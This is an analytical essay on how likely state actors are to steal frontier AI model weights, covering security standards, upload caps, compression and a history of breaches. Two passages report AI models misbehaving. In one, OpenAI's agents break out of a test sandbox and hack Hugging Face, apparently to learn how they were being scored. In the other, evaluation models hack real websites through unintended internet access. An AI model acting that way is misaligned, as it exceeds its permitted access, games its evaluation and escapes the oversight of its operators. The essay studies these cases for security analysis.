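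Karnofsky's admission is better evidence than anything Andreessen or Aschenbrenner offers, because companies seldom volunteer that they cannot protect their most valuable asset. He did have a reason to stress the difficulty, since he was defending a decision to loosen a commitment, but his view of what protection would require matches RAND's.

Critics have also disputed whether Anthropic meets the lower standard it set for itself. Days before activating ASL-3, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard so that it could meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had this access.

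In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's model weights can be no more secure than the Amazon and Google data centres where the company runs its models. He said a corporate espionage team inside a cloud provider could probably get at the weights, although Anthropic promises protection from corporate spies under its ASL-3 security standard. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applies ASL-3 in cloud data centres as it does everywhere else. Staff had also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the less demanding interpretation.

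Outsiders can't settle this without inspecting the systems, but the risk of state theft hardly depends on who is right about the wording. A state can recruit an employee or go through a supplier, and nobody on either side claims that ASL-3 would reliably stop a state that did.

Google DeepMind has since revised the framework that Aschenbrenner criticised. The 2025 version uses RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for the whole industry, so outsiders can't infer from them what level Google has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also revised in 2025, classes dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical" and describes the kinds of security controls each needs, but doesn't tie them to RAND's levels of attacker. In August 2026 Transformer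 reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed the model's release, tightened security and paused some internal use. It was evidently willing to accept some delay for security, at least when a model alarmed it.

Researchers found a flaw that exposed the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seeing this reasoning makes distillation considerably more effective. The researchers reported the flaw in May that year, and the companies still had not fixed it by August. The flaw gave no access to weights, and the evidence that Chinese companies had exploited it was inconclusive. But the delay suggests that Harris and Harris's account of known flaws left open for months was not an isolated case.

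Detection has also failed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi (2026) notes that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An intelligence service would try much harder to stay hidden than those models did. Zvi also describes an Anthropic model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than the company's best released model and that it plans to use only internally. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of systems that have to hold it, but the most valuable model to steal may then be one the public has never seen.

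Kokotajlo's team and Rosen both rate Anthropic and OpenAI below SL3. So a reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the leading companies are between SL2 and SL3 overall, with the weights perhaps a little better protected than the rest.

### Brundage's case against fatalism

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, coined the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think that AI companies can't protect their systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, he rejects that conclusion but accepts most of the reasons people give for it.

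Brundage concedes that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He gives the example of Natanz, where Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant despite serious precautions, reportedly at a cost of about $1 billion. AI systems are complicated and depend on many suppliers, and some employees may be spies or under pressure from one. Security also slows research, and no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so one that halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers into leaving would lose the race. Requiring everyone to have a security clearance would not help, because too many of the important people are not American citizens. Brundage accepts that companies are doing about as much as they think they can, and that this will not stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful models that will exist soon.

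Brundage's optimism is about what companies and governments could build. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which a person can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two. But a model's weights are far too large to memorise, and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. Customers already use models without being able to download them, and employees could work in much the same way. Brundage thinks engineers could design data centres that let questions and answers through but keep the model in, partly by limiting what data can leave and how quickly. He admits that this would be hard, but he hasn't seen an argument that it's impossible.

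He points to two things that people have protected successfully. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, even though the weapons must stay ready for use. Companies that certify websites' identities routinely protect private cryptographic keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day. He thinks most successful attacks exploit faulty software or careless people, and few involve breaking into anything like a vault. Good design could put the weights in something closer to a vault.

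Neither bombs nor cryptographic keys are closely comparable to model weights. Guards will notice a missing bomb, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. A cryptographic key can sit in a small dedicated device, while a company has to load a model's weights onto thousands of chips to serve its customers. The examples still show that a large and sustained effort can protect something valuable without making it useless, but they are weak evidence of how quickly AI companies could do the same.

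Brundage argues that some weights will be worth protecting and that the means of protecting them should exist by then. He answers two objections. The first is that weights are not worth protecting, because the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a rival to OpenAI's o1 cheaply. He replies that DeepSeek's true costs were much higher than the reported few million dollars, and that future models will cost far more to train. The second is that a rival can distil a model instead of stealing it. He replies that distilled copies have tended to be worse than the originals, and that an attacker will sometimes want the actual weights. This second reply has held up less well since Chinese developers began distilling American models on a large scale, but his argument doesn't require it to be true of every model.

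To keep the cost down, he wants governments and companies to share the work. One priority is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip uses it and which RAND's experts also strongly favoured. Another is published, well-tested designs for giving employees access to a model without giving them its weights. In his picture of success, several people have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, guards watch everyone who goes near the chips, equipment at each end of every cable lets through only approved kinds of traffic, and well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in. A company could tighten or loosen these rules depending on how dangerous the model was. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than training an equivalent one, though he doesn't expect perfect safety.

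A group of about 40 people from across the industry has begun work to give American companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, according to a leader of the SL5 Task Force in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Even if the group succeeds, companies would still have to choose to use SL5.

Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Both think current defences would fail against a state's best effort, and both think a large security programme could change that. Brundage gives good reasons to think the risk of theft could fall a long way, but none to think it is low now or will fall before transformative AI arrives.

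### From vulnerability to theft

Almost everyone who has studied the question agrees that no AI company could reliably stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, which RAND calls an OC5 operation. Nearly every other organisation has the same weakness. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies. But states mount so few OC5 operations that most organisations that could not survive one never face one, so the weakness alone does not mean that a state will steal a model. Aschenbrenner's argument accounts for this, since he expects theft only after China makes AI its top priority.

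But the argument for pessimism doesn't require an OC5 operation, because a company below SL4 is not built to withstand a standard OC4 operation either, and leading states run far more of those. China would only have to make an AI company a fairly high priority among its many targets, not the most important one.

Greenblatt has suggested defining SL5 as security that makes a top-priority operation by a leading state fail 80% to 90% of the time over two years. Even SL5 would then leave an annual risk of theft of about 5% to 11% while such an operation continued (1 - 0.9^(1/2) and 1 - 0.8^(1/2)). Dean's two-month standard is looser, since a new, independent attempt every two months would add up to a 46% chance of theft over two years.

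Suppose each level of defence has a 15% chance of failing over two years against an attack of the matching level, which is the middle of Greenblatt's range. Suppose also that each level a defence falls short multiplies the number of such attacks it faces by five. A top-priority operation would then succeed against SL4, which is one level short, with probability 1 - 0.85^5, or 56%, and against SL3, which is two levels short, with probability 1 - 0.85^25, or 98%. The factor of five is a guess. Each of the upper levels of attacker in RAND's scale has about ten times as many people as the level below and at least ten times the budget, but the chance of success may not rise in proportion. With a factor of two, the operation against SL3 would succeed 48% of the time.

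The chance of theft also depends on whether anyone tries. The last two columns of the table compare a case where China has little interest in stealing weights with one where it has a lot. In the low-interest case, there is a 5% chance of an OC5 operation within two years, a 25% chance of an OC4 operation, and a 70% chance of neither. In the high-interest case, the chances are 20%, 50% and 30%.

| Defence | OC4 operation succeeds | OC5 operation succeeds | Theft within two years, low interest | Theft within two years, high interest |
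|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 30% | 69% |
| SL3 | 56% | 98% | 19% | 47% |
| SL4 | 15% | 56% | 7% | 19% |
| SL5 | 3% | 15% | 2% | 5% |

An OC5 operation, the most capable kind of attack, almost always succeeds against a company at SL3, but the chance of theft over two years is only 19% if China has little interest. At SL2 and with high interest, the chance is 69%, so people who consider the companies effectively undefended may also be right that a model will be stolen, provided they are right about China's intentions. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would cut the risk by more than half whether China's interest is low or high.

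The table and the published forecasts can together be used to estimate how likely a state is to attempt a theft. The forecasts suggested a hazard of 10% to 20% a year, which is 19% to 36% over two years. If the companies are at SL3 and an OC4 operation succeeds 56% of the time, those forecasts imply a chance of roughly one in three to two in three that a state mounts such an operation within two years. If the companies are at SL2, the implied chance is about one in five to just over one in three.

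## What the size of a model implies for stealing it

An intruder who breaks into an AI company still has to get a file of several terabytes out of the data centre. Defenders may notice such a large transfer or make it too slow to be useful. The file's size is one of the strongest technical reasons to doubt that a state will steal a frontier model, because it remains an obstacle even after the intruder has defeated the company's other defences.

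Emails and source code are small enough for a thief to copy out quickly. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that model weights are so large that a company might be able to limit the total data leaving its servers to less than the size of the model. Even a thief who controlled every computer inside could then not send the whole file out over the network. The company would only have to enforce the limit on a few cables, without finding the intruder, which is much simpler than securing thousands of computers.

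### Moving eight terabytes

Dean assumes that a frontier model takes up 8 terabytes at the end of 2026. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so sending the file in that time requires

8,000,000 megabytes / 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 megabytes per second

The theft would use about 1.5 megabytes per second, roughly as much as two or three people watching high-definition video. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much other data leaves the building. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generates about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 7 megabytes per second for all its customers together, and the theft would add 22% to it.

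But AI companies also send out pictures, sound and video. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that ten pages of text take up 30 kilobytes and one image 1.5 megabytes, so a customer who receives both gets about 50 times as much data as from the text alone. If pictures, sound and video made OpenAI's traffic 50 times larger, the theft would add less than half a percent to it. So a frontier model is not too large to steal unnoticed from a company that lets data out freely.

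A strict cap changes the result. If M is the size of the file, c the cap and f the share of the permitted traffic that the thief can use, the transfer takes

T = M / (c × f)

Greenblatt expects f to be small because most of the traffic is answers to real customers. If the cap is 1 megabyte per second and a thief can use a tenth of it, stealing 8 terabytes would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

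Such a cap is only practical if the company can still serve its customers. Greenblatt argues that the total data a company's best model sends out over its lifetime probably won't be vastly larger than the model itself, because a company that expected to use a model that heavily would do better to spend more on training it. But he allows that the output could be a few orders of magnitude larger, and a factor of 1,000 would make the cap unworkable unless the company could shrink the output.

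Greenblatt suggests compressing the model's output with a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. One copy of the weaker model runs inside the protected data centre and another outside. It can predict most of what the stronger model writes, so only the unpredictable part has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt imagines a 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes. But in his colleague Fabien Roger's experiment with small models, the output shrank only to just under one bit per token, and a tenth of a bit looked unachievable without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself.

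Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compress text further by first asking the model to rewrite its answer briefly. This reduces the text to about 3% of its original size, which would turn OpenAI's 7 megabytes per second into about 0.2. They also tried having a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits left the data centre per problem. The small model then solved many problems it had previously got wrong, but on most tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and the large model's answers never added more than about nine percentage points. Shorter answers therefore look like a practical way to tighten a cap on text, but the ten-bit method does not yet replace access to the large model.

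### The sizes assumed in *AI 2027*

Dean's supplement to the scenario gives a file size and a transfer rate for each stage. It assumes one byte per weight, so 8 terabytes corresponds to 8 trillion weights.

| Date | File size | Assumed rate per month | Time at that rate | Rate needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 4 months | 0.4 MB/s |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB | 4 months | 0.8 MB/s |
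| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB | 3.2 months | 1.5 MB/s |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2 months | 1.9 MB/s |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB | 2 months | 1.5 MB/s |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 2 months | 1.0 MB/s |

Dean presents the monthly rates as the ones a thief would need, and defines a successful theft as one that takes under two months. The rates before 2027 are too low for a theft to finish in that time. In the scenario, the files shrink after April 2027 because automated research finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

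The leading American companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, so the 2026 figure is hard to check. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion weights for a model like GPT-4, or 1.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits Dean's figure for 2024. For current models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers only to terabytes, which could mean 2 or 8. For a frontier model in late 2026, 1 to 10 terabytes seems reasonable, and stealing a model that size over 60 days would require transferring between 0.2 and 1.9 megabytes per second.

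### The limits companies have announced

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block a transfer if unusual traffic suggests a theft. Anthropic said it expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being caught. The announcement gives no figure for the limits.

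ASL-3 is aimed mainly at non-state attackers, but a limit on outgoing data slows a state's hackers just as much, as long as they can't disable it. They are more likely to be able to disable it if it is only a software setting.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force's first draft standard, therefore calls for a hardware cap on outgoing data that holds even if nobody detects the intruder. The weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where that is not true.

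Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, so the companies know about the idea, though they may not have adopted it. A company that trains across several sites today needs fast connections between them, which a thief may be able to exploit.

### Why size may protect less than it seems

The argument from size was more convincing when people expected models to keep growing quickly. In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt wrote that he had lost confidence in it partly because models were getting smaller, particularly at OpenAI. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights, which is 0.1 terabytes at one byte each. But o1-mini was a small, cheap model, not OpenAI's best. Much of what models like it generate is also hidden reasoning that never has to leave the data centre,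 so a company could set a lower upload limit. A reviewer of the post replied that the shrinkage was a one-off and that models would almost certainly grow again from 2026.

The thief may also not need the whole file. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text and then improve it with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. China already has good base models. If most of an American model's advantage comes from the later training, a thief might be able to capture that advantage in a much smaller file and transfer it to a Chinese model. Greenblatt thinks this possibility makes a moderate difference, but he is unsure whether the later training or the base model will hold most of the value. Stealing only part of the model's ability this way would not count as weight theft as defined here, though it could matter almost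 as much.

Compression is the most direct challenge to the argument. Companies already shrink models somewhat to run them more cheaply, but they need the smaller version to work immediately. A thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues found that accepting this damage lets a thief make models 16 to 100 times smaller, and they estimate that this could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

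They measure the saving against weights stored at two bytes each. Dean's files already use one byte per weight, so compression would make them 8 to 50 times smaller. At 1.5 megabytes per second, transferring them would then take between just over a day and about a week, instead of 60 days.

Evidence for such large savings at the frontier is limited. Brown and colleagues fully tested the method only on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, both more than a thousand times smaller than Dean's assumed frontier model. The larger one lost more accuracy, though it was also repaired much less. They have some indirect evidence that big models compress better, but they did not test how well a big model works after being compressed this way. It is safer to assume that a thief could shrink a frontier model from Dean's figure by a factor of about eight than by a factor of fifty.

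### Which attackers size stops

A slow transfer gives the company more time to notice it. If d is the chance of detection on any one day, the chance of finishing a T-day transfer undetected is (1 - d)^T. The table uses Dean's 8 terabytes, the eightfold compression, and the strict cap from the earlier example.

| Transfer | Days | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strict cap, compressed | 7.5 | 99% | 93% | 68% |
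| No strict cap, full size | 60 | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| Strict cap, compressed | 116 | 89% | 31% | Under 1% |
| Strict cap, full size | 926 | 40% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Brown and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives an intruder an even chance of staying hidden for almost two years. But sending out terabytes should be easier to detect than simply remaining in a network, so 1% may be more accurate for a company that watches its outgoing traffic. At that rate, a strict cap reduces the chance of finishing a compressed transfer from 93% to 31%. The same cap helps much less if the company doesn't watch its traffic.

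None of this stops someone who can reach the machines, because 8 terabytes fits on a portable storage device. Greenblatt recognises this but would still count forcing thieves into physical theft as a big win. Their agents would have to get past guards and searches, and could be arrested, whereas hackers can work from another country. He estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could achieve this fairly cheaply, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He gave these figures before he became less optimistic about the size of models, and he is not a security expert.

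Size therefore gives the most protection against criminals and against a state's ordinary hacking operations, which RAND classes as OC4. It gives less against insiders with physical access and against an OC5 operation, which could combine hacking with bribery or a compromised supplier. SL4 requires protection against people inside the company and against the theft of copies held elsewhere, so the reviewer who expected models to grow again was too optimistic in thinking that upload limits could take a company from SL2 to SL4 almost by themselves.

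Suppose that 70% of the OC4 operations that would otherwise succeed depend on sending the weights over a network, that a strict cap blocks two-thirds of those, and that a third of the blocked operations succeed another way. The cap then lowers the overall chance of success by about 31% (0.7 × 2/3 × 2/3). The inputs are guesses, but the reduction is unlikely to be close to zero or close to total. For a company with only loose limits, it might be 10% or less. A forecaster should not apply the full reduction to a company already rated at SL3, because Dean treats restricting fast internet connections as the main step towards that level.

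### Secrets have no such protection

Algorithmic secrets are too small for a cap on outbound data to protect. Dean's measure of a serious leak is one kilobyte from the ten most valuable kilobytes of a company's recent insights. One kilobyte is about 170 words, which someone could memorise. A complete training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, would be about 2 megabytes. A thief could copy it out in two seconds under the same cap that would delay theft of the weights for years.

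Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in their workshop said some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A company can keep weights off its employees' laptops, but researchers need to know the insights and have them on their own machines to do their work.

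So if American companies cap outgoing data, China has more reason to steal the secrets instead. That would reduce the chance of weight theft much more than the total damage from espionage.

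## The public record of breaches at AI companies

AI companies have lost secrets, source code and a few models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted reports of other breaches but found no documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. When the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers, it discussed theft as a future danger, and Faisal's account of the story includes no past case.

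The publicly known incidents help show how breaches happen at AI companies and how long outsiders take to learn of them. Both matter when judging how reassuring it is that no theft has been confirmed.

### Weights that leaked from authorised users

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a model resembling those of the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model.

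In both cases the weights leaked from copies the developer had given to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers. There was no sign that a state was involved in either leak. Neither model was the best of its time, so neither leak would count as the theft of a frontier model even if a state had been responsible.

Both leaks became public almost at once because the leakers wanted other people to have the files. An intelligence service would want to keep the files to itself, so these cases can't show how quickly the world would learn of a state's theft.

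### Secrets, source code and a hidden recorder

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology and took details about the design of its systems, but did not reach the computers where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because no customer or partner had lost information, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach became public in July 2024, when two people familiar with it spoke to the *Times*.

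The public record shows no state involvement in the OpenAI breach but does not rule it out. OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but a skilled state operation would try to give that impression. The company also did not call the FBI, whose staff might have recognised such an operation.

The theft from Google is the most serious case to have reached a verdict. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together to train and run large models. According to the indictment, he was also working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China. Google began investigating in December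 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Economic espionage is a crime only if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The jury found that Ding met this standard, but it did not have to find that the Chinese government had recruited or directed him, and his own company also stood to gain. The case is good evidence that an employee can take valuable AI secrets for a year, to China's benefit, without his employer noticing. It is much weaker evidence that an employee could take model weights unnoticed, because they are far larger than the documents Ding copied.

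In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying trade secrets about its model Grok to his own devices shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The case has no apparent connection to a state, but if xAI's allegations are true, an insider got confidential files out of a leading AI company, and the company noticed within weeks.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to the public. The leak included the software that surrounds the model but not the model itself. The code still had some value to a rival. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that it contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy Anthropic's product (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Chinese developers could read how the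 defence worked. Earlier that month, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview.

A case from autumn 2026 looks more like traditional spying. On or around 30 September, OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices (TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026)). The authorities arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him (SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)).

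Prosecutors said the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and infant son used to fly to Saudi Arabia that month (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). By 25 November he was out on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

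No court has tested these claims. A recorder in a meeting room can pick up plans and algorithmic secrets, but it can't copy a model. If prosecutors prove all the claims, they will have shown that a government with no leading AI company of its own was willing to run an agent inside OpenAI. Estimates that consider only China would then be slightly too low.

### Use of a model without a copy of it

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. That month an outsider warned the company that other people were using it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's later account. A few contractors at firms that label data for the company had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send questions to a model. The route stayed open for several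 weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and did not enter the company's core networks, and nothing links them to a state.

The contractors tried Mythos without stealing it, although Lohn argued that same month that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do, since it could not just try it. A state could have paid or planted such a contractor and would have learned a good deal about the model with much less effort than taking the weights would require.

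OpenAI said that its own AI systems broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. No state directed them, and there is no confirmation that they took any of OpenAI's weights.

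The incident still matters for state theft because it showed that a leading company could lose control of activity on its own systems and that AI agents can now carry out a serious intrusion against an AI company. A state with comparable agents could attempt more thefts with the same number of skilled people. In April, Lohn had called that danger "more hypothetical than realized", but that description was harder to defend after July.

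### How long the public takes to find out

Some of these incidents became public within days and others took more than a year.

| Incident | First known act | Became public | Delay | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's theft from Google | May 2022 | March 2024 | 22 months | Criminal charges |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | 15 to 18 months | Sources spoke to a newspaper |
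| LLaMA | March 2023 | March 2023 | Days | The leaker posted the files |
| Mistral's old model | January 2024 | January 2024 | Days | The leaker posted the files |
| xAI's trade secrets (alleged) | July 2025 | August 2025 | About a month | The company sued |
| Claude Code | March 2026 | March 2026 | Days | The code was openly online |
| OpenAI's meeting room (alleged) | September 2026 or earlier | October 2026 | At least two weeks | An arrest |

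The cases most like espionage are those in which someone secretly took information. Ding's thefts and the forum intrusion took the longest to emerge. xAI's case emerged sooner, if its allegations are true, but xAI could sue a named former employee in the country where he lived. A company that finds traces of a foreign hacker usually has nobody to sue.

The table also understates the delays, because it can only include incidents that are already public. A theft from 2024 that becomes public in 2028, for example, would be missing.

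The time taken to detect state intrusions elsewhere varies just as much. Hackers whom American officials linked to China took records from the Starwood hotel chain and went unnoticed for about four years. Those who took security clearance files from the American government went unnoticed for roughly a year. In 2023, the State Department noticed Chinese hackers reading its email after about a month. The longer delays fit what RAND's experts said about advanced intrusions.

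AI companies do not seem unusually good at finding their own problems. Anthropic learned of the misuse of Mythos Preview from an outside tip. Its filters against biological weapons were also off for about 50,000 outside contractors for eleven months, and the same setting turned off the logging of flagged conversations. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The filter lapse was a failure of safety controls, and systems that guard weights may get closer attention. But the missing logs are worrying because investigators need logs to discover a theft afterward.

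A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure would embarrass it, alarm its customers and perhaps reveal to the thief how it found out. The American government might want secrecy for the last reason too. In 2023 OpenAI recognised no duty to tell anyone about a breach. Lohn says that newer laws in California and New York make only "generic demands for incident reporting", and he suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency could require AI companies to report breaches. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among priorities in AI security, after deterrence, which suggests that the existing channels are poor.

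Companies that sell shares to the public also have a legal reason not to hide a theft. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that state-backed actors might put pressure on its staff. A company that gave such warnings while hiding a known theft of its main product would risk lawsuits. If the filing had disclosed a theft, newspapers would have reported it. Anthropic therefore probably does not know of a theft, though one could have happened without its knowledge.

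Detection may also be improving. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence to watch for risks among its staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. These hires make the companies more likely to notice a future theft, but help much less in detecting one that happened in 2024.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of news, that a state has already stolen a frontier model. Let q be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. The probability of a past theft, given that the public knows of none, is

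p(1 - q) / (p(1 - q) + 1 - p)

A prior probability p of 30% that a state has already stolen a frontier model corresponds to a hazard of about 9% a year over the three and three-quarter years since OpenAI released GPT-4, and is just below the range that the published forecasts suggest. If half of thefts would be public by now, the absence of a publicly known theft lowers the probability to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18%. If only a fifth would be, the probability falls to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%.

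Whether to use a half or a fifth depends heavily on when a theft would have happened. Models have become more valuable each year, so a past theft is more likely to be recent, and a recent theft has had little time to become public. The figures below are guesses, but they follow the pattern of known disclosure delays.

| Year of theft | Share of any thefts so far | Chance that the public knows by December 2026 | Product |
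|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 2025 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2026 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| All years | 100% | | 19.5% |

On these assumptions, almost half of the oldest thefts would be public, but only about a fifth of all thefts would be. If the thefts were spread evenly over the four years, that share would rise to 26%, and the probability of a past theft would be 24%. For the share to reach a half, the public would have to learn of most thefts within a year or so, which would be unusually fast for a state operation. A fifth is therefore closer to the truth than a half, and the lack of a confirmed case should lower someone's probability of a past theft from 30% to about 25%.

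The lack of any publicly known theft of a leading model should have more effect on people who believe that theft is routine. Insiders told Harris and Harris that states were "regularly" stealing leading models. Suppose someone finds this 80% likely and takes it to mean five thefts, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being public by now. The chance that all five would still be secret is only 33%, so the person should lower the 80% to about 57%. If they took the claim to mean a single theft, they should lower it only to 76%. The thefts might not be independent, though, since a spy with a reliable hidden route could use it five times without being detected.

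The record is even less help in choosing between a low and a high annual hazard of theft, because almost four years without a confirmed theft are compatible with both. If the hazard since GPT-4 has been 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 17%, compared with about 57% at 20% a year. Assuming a fifth of thefts are public by now, and counting only the first theft, the chance of hearing nothing is 97% at the lower hazard and 89% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two hazards equally likely would now give the higher one 48%, or 44% if half of thefts would be public.

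### Whether a theft would show in Chinese models

If China had stolen the best American model, its own models might be expected to catch up, but they have not. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. If China had been stealing each new American model as it appeared and passing it to Chinese companies, the gap should have been a matter of weeks.

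This is a fairly strong argument that China has not regularly stolen models and used them openly. It is a much weaker argument against a single theft, or against thefts that China kept secret, because a stolen model could go unnoticed for several reasons.

A state that steals a model may not want to share it. Lohn points out that the leading models are starting to give their owners an advantage in finding software vulnerabilities. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for that with a modest number of chips, and its advantage would last longer if nobody knew about the theft. Giving the model to a commercial developer could expose the theft, because Chinese companies often publish their weights and an American company could compare the published weights with its own, much as Mistral recognised its leaked model.

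The thief may also be unable to make full use of a stolen model. China doesn't have enough chips to serve millions of customers, and the weights don't include the knowledge needed to build a successor. A model stolen in early 2025 would now be worse than what Chinese companies offer for free. A single theft could have closed the gap for a few months and had no visible effect by the end of 2026.

A developer might instead use the stolen model to produce training data for its own model. The result would look much like the distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI have accused Chinese companies of. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether an improvement came from answers the developer bought or weights a spy stole.

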